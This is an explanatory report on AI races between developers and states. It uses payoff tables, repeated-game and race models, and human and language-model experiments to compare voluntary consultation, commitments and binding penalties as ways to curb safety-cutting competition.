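# Voluntary consultation and binding intervention as ways to reduce the risks of an AI race

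## AI races and the three kinds of remedy

An AI race is a competition in which being first, or staying ahead, is worth so much that each competitor has a reason to cut safety. The competitors can be companies or states. The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and several Chinese firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the Chinese firms, Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work) with more than $53 billion of investment.

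The states are chiefly the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. But they doubted that a full race to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work) had begun by mid-2025, since governments were putting little money into frontier systems and staff still moved between laboratories and countries. That doubt looks weaker now, at least for the companies. In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

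Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class AI racing as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate danger, because developers in a hurry release systems before testing them properly. This makes deliberate misuse, loss of control and wider social damage more likely.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon agreed, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify the obstacle to pacing: a firm has little reason to hold back if it expects its competitors to keep racing. Whether talks and promises can overcome that obstacle, or whether penalties or pressure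 are needed, depends on what the rivals stand to gain and lose.

### Why developers spend less on safety than they want to

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made the early case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with the ordinary reasons a company has to make safe products: customers pay more for them, courts make the company pay for harm, and regulators fine it or forbid the sale. They argue that all of these are weak in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and often its makers cannot either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A disaster could cost more than the company owns, and the company has little reason to consider damages it could never pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move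 to another.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to test less, because the time and money spent on testing could go into speed, which is worth more when a rival may get there first. If one company trims its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others trim too. This race to the bottom leaves the companies in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, winning is barely worth the effort. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues explain that regulation, liability and the market have together raised "the bottom" to a level most people accept. That explanation favours binding rules more than the title of their paper suggests.

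Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. It also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this; they use the assumption as a worst case and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. A price war, like a race to cut safety, leaves every firm worse off than a truce would. But customers gain from lower prices, while the public is harmed when firms compete by cutting safety.

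### One race, two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, reduces the problem to a small table. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back and spend as much on safety as both would like, or to race. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the case for racing.

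| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Suppose A promises to hold back. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, set two tests for whether a listener should believe such a message. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do as promised. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A's promise fails both tests, because A still does better by racing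 if B believes it, and A wants B to hold back whatever A plans to do. B therefore learns nothing from the promise, and would race even if it believed A.

Now let some authority fine any developer that races, and let the fine be worth 1.5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, getting 3 rather than 2.5. If B races, A still does best to race. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. A promise to hold back is self-committing here, and talk can be enough to prevent a race.

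Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. With a fine of 1.5, under the rule in Askell and colleagues, A should hold back if 3*p* is greater than 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above one half. A fine of 1.8 lowers the required confidence to 20 percent. With a fine below 1, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With a fine above 2, holding back is better whatever B does, so the two have nothing left to discuss. Talk is therefore useful when the fine is between 1 and 2. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If the authority catches only half of those who race, it needs a fine of 3 to have the effect of 1.5.

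A shared loss can have a similar effect. If racing by either side brings a risk of disaster worth a loss of 2 to both, a lone racer gets 2, the side that held back gets −2, and two racers get 0 each. Restraint is again the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), and A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it does the same. A worse disaster lowers that threshold but never to zero, because a developer that expects its rival to race anyway doesn't reduce the risk by holding back. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a second racer adds enough danger.

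Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an assurance game without a fine. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperating. They ask readers to trust the order of such numbers, not their size, and the same caution applies to the fines and losses above.

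People disagree about which game the real race resembles, and much of the disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, where racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, both states are forced to race if a catastrophe would do little harm. If it would do more harm, they are in an assurance game, and if it would do more still, both pause. The forced race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Developers who think the danger is small may not face a dilemma at all. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better than two safe ones until the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent. Different parts of one race can also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as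 prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Firms that interact repeatedly can also sometimes restrain each other without a regulator.

In laboratory experiments, people do a little better than the theory predicts. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) reports an experiment in which students played both games for money, ten rounds of each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one partner could announce a move beforehand. Announcements raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 22 to 40 percent, and the share of pairs who made matching choices in the stag hunt from 51 to 84 percent. Players who promised to cooperate did so more than nine times in ten in the stag hunt, but only about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, which is too unreliable to justify giving up a lead.

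The stag hunt figures probably overstate how well talk would work as a remedy for AI races. A player who deserted the hunt in that experiment earned the same whatever the partner did, and so gained nothing by lying. A developer that races earns more when its rival holds back (2.5 against 0.5 in the second table), so it has a motive to feign restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this motive made promises worthless in such games. Farrell and Rabin take his objection seriously but still expect talk to help a good deal. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) supports them within limits. In groups of four, chat before play raised cooperation from near zero to almost complete when the incentives clearly favoured cooperating, but failed when they only barely favoured it.

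### The remedies on one scale

One can order the remedies by how little they depend on a rival's goodwill.

- Voluntary consultation means talks in which rivals share information and views on risk, with no duty to act on them. Safety staff from two developers who compare test results before a release are consulting.
- A voluntary commitment is a stated promise to act in a certain way that no law enforces. OpenAI made one in 2018, when it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first.
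- Binding intervention is a rule with a penalty, or a power to stop the activity, behind it. Law, contract or treaty can supply it. The European Union's AI Act, with its fines for developers that break their duties, is an example.
- Competitive intervention is an attempt to change a race by competing in it or by weakening a rival. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China belong here, and so does a developer's effort to win customers and staff by being the safest, in the hope of starting a race to the top.

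The four steps involve three kinds of remedy, since consultation and commitment are both voluntary, and each kind affects the payoff table differently. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust in the other side, a better result from mutual restraint, a smaller loss for whoever holds back alone, a smaller gain for whoever races alone, and a worse result when everybody races. Talk mainly affects trust. It can affect the other four only by changing what people believe about them, whereas a fine changes the payoffs themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction between verification, which gives information about whether a rival complies, and enforcement, which increases the penalty for cheating.

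Competitive intervention is attractive because it needs nobody's consent, but the rival responds to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary. They also worry that the harshest form of intervention, a threat to sabotage or even bomb a rival's data centers, could lead to military escalation.

Real arrangements often fall between the steps. In the United States, a company can choose whether to make a public promise to consumers, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking it as a deceptive practice. A regulator can also back an industry scheme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose sanctions. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be why observers rate the Institute above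 Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, which lacked such an arrangement.

### Four ways consultation could work

Talks might correct beliefs about risk. A developer will overestimate the value of racing if it underestimates the danger, and it will see no point in restraint if it thinks its rivals don't care about safety. Askell and colleagues stress common knowledge, because shared concern helps more when everyone knows that the others are worried too. Beliefs do change, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees China's AI industry finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. The objection is that agreeing about the danger does not remove a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Days later, in the Council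 on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thought that competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Sharing information can even do harm. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a 2016 model that knowing too much about a rival's progress can raise the risk of disaster.

Consultation may also build trust. Companies that explain their release decisions, admit visitors or let outsiders examine their systems give rivals reason to expect restraint. Askell and colleagues recommend doing this in small steps, so that a company gains little by cheating at any one step. But trustworthiness is easy to fake. A developer that intends to race has good reason to join the talks and sound careful, and it may not have released its most capable models. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms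 can hide their capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

Rivals who talk can also agree on shared standards, such as common tests, benchmarks and definitions of a dangerous result. Without these, Askell and colleagues note, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, and so no clear breach for the others to respond to. But competitors who meet to agree on conduct may agree on what suits them. Antitrust law discourages rivals from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense mostly support that caution. Askell and colleagues accept that safety collaboration must comply with those laws. Critics of the 2026 calls for pacing raised a similar worry about government intervention, that it would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. If only the rivals who set a standard follow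 it, outsiders can also free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without showing any.

Finally, consultation may prepare the way for law. Regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and bad rules can increase risk. Developers who have already tried a practice can show regulators what is workable. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, arguing that it would make all companies invest in safeguards. But industries sometimes regulate themselves to keep the government out, so consultation can also take the place of law.

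### What to ask of each case

The payoff table suggests six questions to ask about any attempt at restraint, from the genetic engineers' moratorium of 1974 to the White House Accord of September 2026.

1. How many rivals are there? If each is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, and one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, a developer with one rival can be fairly confident. With seven rivals the odds fall below half.
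2. How much does a rival gain by defecting, that is, by racing while the others hold back? This is the gap between 4 and 3 in the first table, and it tends to widen when the competitors are close.
3. Can the others see a defection, and how soon? A secret training run is harder to notice than a public release.
4. What does a defector lose when the others catch it? The loss may be a fine, a license, customers, or only some embarrassment.
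5. Is there a regulatory backstop, meaning a public authority able to impose harsher terms if self-regulation fails?
6. Did behaviour change, by some measure other than the participants' own account? Signatures and meetings are easy to count. Accidents, emissions, testing time and delayed releases are better evidence, provided one can also say what would have happened without the agreement.

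## Game models of rivals who slow down without a regulator

The payoff tables describe a single choice, but AI developers face the same choice again with every new model. A company that breaks a truce this year faces its rivals' response next year. That prospect can make restraint the better choice even when each company would gain by racing today and no authority can punish it.

### The threat of a future race

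Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma without a fine (the first payoff table) in every round. Each holds back until the other races, then races forever, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *δ* be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so a patient company has a *δ* close to 1.

If A holds back forever, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) today. If A races, it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when

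3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. At a *δ* of 0.8, for example, holding back is worth 15 and racing is worth 12.

A bigger prize for racing alone raises the threshold, and so does slow detection. If racing alone pays 8 instead of 4, *δ* must be at least 0.83. If the prize stays at 4 but B needs four rounds to notice that A is racing, A collects 4 in each of those rounds before B retaliates, and *δ* must be at least 0.84.

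The value of *δ* depends on how likely a next round is, as well as on patience. If a company values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's but sees an even chance that somebody wins the race outright before then, its *δ* is 0.475 and the truce fails. This is a serious problem for AI, where developers are often tempted by a lead so large that nobody could retaliate afterwards. A known final round is worse still. Both sides race in it because no later punishment is possible, so they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides race from the start.

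A shared danger makes the truce easier to keep. If any racing brings a 10 percent chance per round of permanently ruining both companies, the required *δ* falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and at 50 percent it falls to 0.31. But the trigger, a return to racing, works as a punishment only if a race is worse for both companies than restraint. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, that is true only when the risk of ruin is high enough.

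Even very patient companies may race. If A expects B to race forever, A does best to race too, whatever its *δ*. When both companies are patient enough, both racing and both slowing down are therefore stable outcomes. They still have to settle on slowing down, which is better for both, and talking can help them do that.

### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, built a model of this kind for AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

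A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate *β*. Development costs nothing.

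When both firms are level with the threshold, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β* if they race. If they pace, moving exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and they run no risk. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth rate, so both do better by pacing when the hazard is greater than that. Since the true hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the true hazard does.

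A firm facing a rival that always races has a different calculation. If it has a small lead and slows to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth and escapes the danger only until the rival catches up. That is worth doing only if the hazard is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which gives these results:

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes when both firms start at the safety threshold |
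|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting truce |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing; the plan of always racing is no longer stable |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. Pacing together is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival catches up. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about alone, so a credible conversation could help them a great deal. Below the lower cutoff, it wouldn't help, because each firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing offers.

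Faster safety progress makes a truce easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Timing matters too, since two firms that could keep a truce if they began early could fail to reach one if they began late. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race while they are below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are moderately above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long and expose them to too much danger. A firm with a lead may also race a little further before it lets the other catch up.

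### Hidden progress and mistrust

The game so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In reality, developers have more advanced models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that cheats can use the lag to build a lead that its rival can never close.

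Pacing cannot last if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, but it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag, which depends heavily on the hazard. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profit while its rival stands still. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09, long enough for profit to grow by about a fifth.

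Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer, and name METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A firm has a selfish reason to grant this access, because it gains a truce with its rivals. But this version of the model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until the firm deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster while still internal, a rival that learned of it only at deployment would be too late to prevent the disaster, however large the penalty.

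Monitoring can also do harm when trust is weak. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related race in which the danger comes from development itself and a firm that stops can never restart. They begin with remarks by two executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

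This difficulty disappears if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. Once the hazard outweighs the gain from pushing on alone, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival takes time to notice, the firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, it becomes a stable outcome for both firms to race until disaster.

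If each firm also fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, faster news about whether the other has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes a promise to stop on the same day harder to keep, because each firm loses little by carrying on until it has proof that the other has stopped.

In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. A joint stop is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, rational firms can again stop. Such low trust is enough for a joint stop only because disaster comes so quickly in this example, but the pattern shows that moderately good monitoring can be worse than poor monitoring.

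### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

The argument for openness about capabilities conflicts with an older result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams that each make one decision. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

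A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When *µ* is 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
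|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. At an enmity of 1, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, so with a lead of 0.1 it accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, at least when capability matters a great deal.

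The result has exceptions. When *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. Complete ignorance is always safest, but no policy could easily restore it among companies that publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies add to the danger by revealing how far apart they are. The model gives no reason to withhold accident reports, safety methods or evidence of danger, but a test for dangerous capabilities also reveals how capable a system is. An outside evaluator might reduce this problem by confirming that each developer has kept its promises without publishing who is ahead. However, nobody in the model can respond to what a rival does, so information can't help to enforce a truce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers reveal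 their progress because rivals can respond to it. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether the companies have already agreed to hold back.

The effect of public knowledge on safety also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes, and call a race more decisive when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is above 6. At that level, the leader wins about 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and about 95 percent with a lead of 0.5.

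Secrecy can also make a laggard reckless. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the risky American build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts. They illustrate decisiveness with a wartime example. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. Secrecy and haste increased as the path to a bomb became clearer. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because other explanations, above all the war itself, fit the same events.

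Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty has a similar effect in their model of two states. Pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when neither state is sure that anyone can build superintelligence. If this is right, voluntary restraint becomes harder as the technology matures and uncertainty falls, which is also when the public is likely to want restraint most.

### Promises with a penalty attached

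Another group of models drops the assumption that developers calculate everything in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who try out strategies and tend to copy those that earn more. Two developers at a time race for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

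When the prize is large and the race is short, small profits along the way hardly matter. One can then write the payoffs as shares of the prize, counting a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast as worth 1.5 times as much:

| Risk of a setback | Both safe, each gets | Both unsafe, each gets | Unsafe against safe, the unsafe one gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
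| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing. When unsafe play carries a 20 percent risk, developers earn more if they all play unsafe than if they all play safe. At 60 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 90 percent safe play spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues put the boundaries between these three cases at 33 and 78 percent. The middle range is the only one where the population settles on unsafe play although everyone would do better with safety.

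They also tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the other side's last move, which is more forgiving than the grim trigger. In a short race for a large prize, it makes no difference because the unsafe developer wins before retaliation can hurt it, which is again the problem of the missing next round. In a long race, where the profits along the way matter more than the prize, safe and conditionally safe developers come to dominate.

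A regulator that punishes all risk-taking helps in the dilemma range but reduces the developers' gains when the risk is below 33 percent. It may not know how large the risk is, since the risks of a new technology often become clear only after people have adopted it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models two developers who choose whether to sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. One that signs and then breaks the agreement is slowed down, either by its partner, which takes some loss in doing so, or by an outside institution.

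This arrangement works better than punishing everybody. At low risk, developers go ahead after openly declining to sign. In much of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to sign, play safe with other signatories, punish signatories who cheat, and race against anyone who refuses to sign. Because refusals are open, careful developers know whom they are dealing with and no longer lose to a rival they had trusted.

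The word "voluntary" in the title can mislead, because developers choose whether to sign but are bound once they do. The penalty in the main examples is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. When punishing harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat anyway. When an institution imposes a penalty half as large, the agreement reduces unsafe play less in the dilemma range. With no penalty and a 60 percent risk, a developer that cheats an honest partner gets 0.6, compared with 0.5 if it keeps its word.

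The result therefore supports contracts, licences and other enforceable promises, but not pledges that a company can break without penalty. Han and colleagues suggest penalising cheats through legal contracts or damage to their reputation, but a rival would need an unusually strong contract to slow a frontier developer by two-thirds.

The case against over-regulation relies on a narrow measure of welfare, the average payoff of the developers. At a 30 percent risk, two unsafe developers get 0.525 each and two safe ones get 0.5, so by this measure a 5 percent gain is worth a 30 percent chance of a setback. Han and colleagues found in 2019 that the boundaries stay the same when the racers share the damage. But the measure leaves out people outside the race. If an AI disaster would harm them too, the range in which risk-taking is good for society is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

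### More rivals, disputed risks and mixed motives

Most of these models have only two competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study races with more. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance that artificial general intelligence ends in catastrophe rises.

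When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects that achieving the goal will do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep investing. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on that executive's company.

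The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Extra resources always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. With few firms, they can also reduce the risk, because firms spend part of them on safety, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they increase the risk above the critical number. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when many firms are racing but increase it when there are few. The model also gives some support to voluntary action, since rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, but it gives no reason to think an ordinary announcement would be credible. A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds on this model and quantifies the separate pressures to race.

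The analysis so far assumes that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose instead that one firm in the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* puts the hazard at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.4. The rival expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing, whatever the other firm does, and 0.400 from pacing. It therefore races, and the more worried firm cannot maintain the truce alone. Evidence that raised the rival's estimate above 0.5 would make pacing possible without changing the real payoffs. This is the strongest argument in these models for voluntary consultation about risk, but the evidence has to persuade the most sceptical competitor, and each competitor knows that the others gain if it slows down.

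Rivals may not slow down even if they agree that the danger is grave. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that decides when each deploys its system, so a larger catastrophe does not deter them. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their model a firm that slows down can reduce the danger or prompt its rival to do so.

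A laggard may also see the danger but race anyway because of what it could gain. In one of the situations that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading state pauses out of fear of catastrophe, and the state behind it tries to overtake because the pause improves its chances. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower also races, but only until it draws level, and then it joins the truce.

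Finally, companies and their leaders want more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about the wider losses from a disaster would find pacing easier to sustain. Other motives, such as enmity, make it harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent when capabilities are public. Even without greed or national rivalry, a developer convinced that its competitors would use powerful AI badly has high enmity in this sense, and so has the same reason to cut safety when one of them comes close.

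## Experiments on talk, penalties and the fear of falling behind

Game models show what calculating players would do, but people often play differently. Two studies from 2026 tested how people behave in a game built to resemble an AI race. Older experiments tested whether talk and fines help people cooperate in other dilemmas, and whether fear of a catastrophe can keep a group cooperating.

### People in an AI race

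For the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

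Unsafe choices were dangerous only for a player who won or tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules give these expected earnings:

| Highest risk | Both always Safe, each expects | Both always Unsafe, each expects | Participants' Unsafe choices |
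|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the 90 percent level, two reckless players could expect to lose nearly everything, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. One possible reason is that a single Unsafe choice was enough to win against somebody who always chose Safe. Even at the 90 percent level, that choice raised expected earnings over nine rounds from 59 units to about 99.

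Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a taste for risk, which they measured by offering each person six gambles before the race, would affect how people played. The data supported neither prediction. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

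The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. It appeared after both players had chosen Safe, when each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

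Even the effect of the rival's move is uncertain. The researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. When they accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect shrank by about half and narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real and companies behave the same way, reassuring them about a rival's conduct could improve safety more than another warning about the danger. But the players could not talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether a promise would have reassured them.

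### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same game, each against itself. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and people 56 percent.

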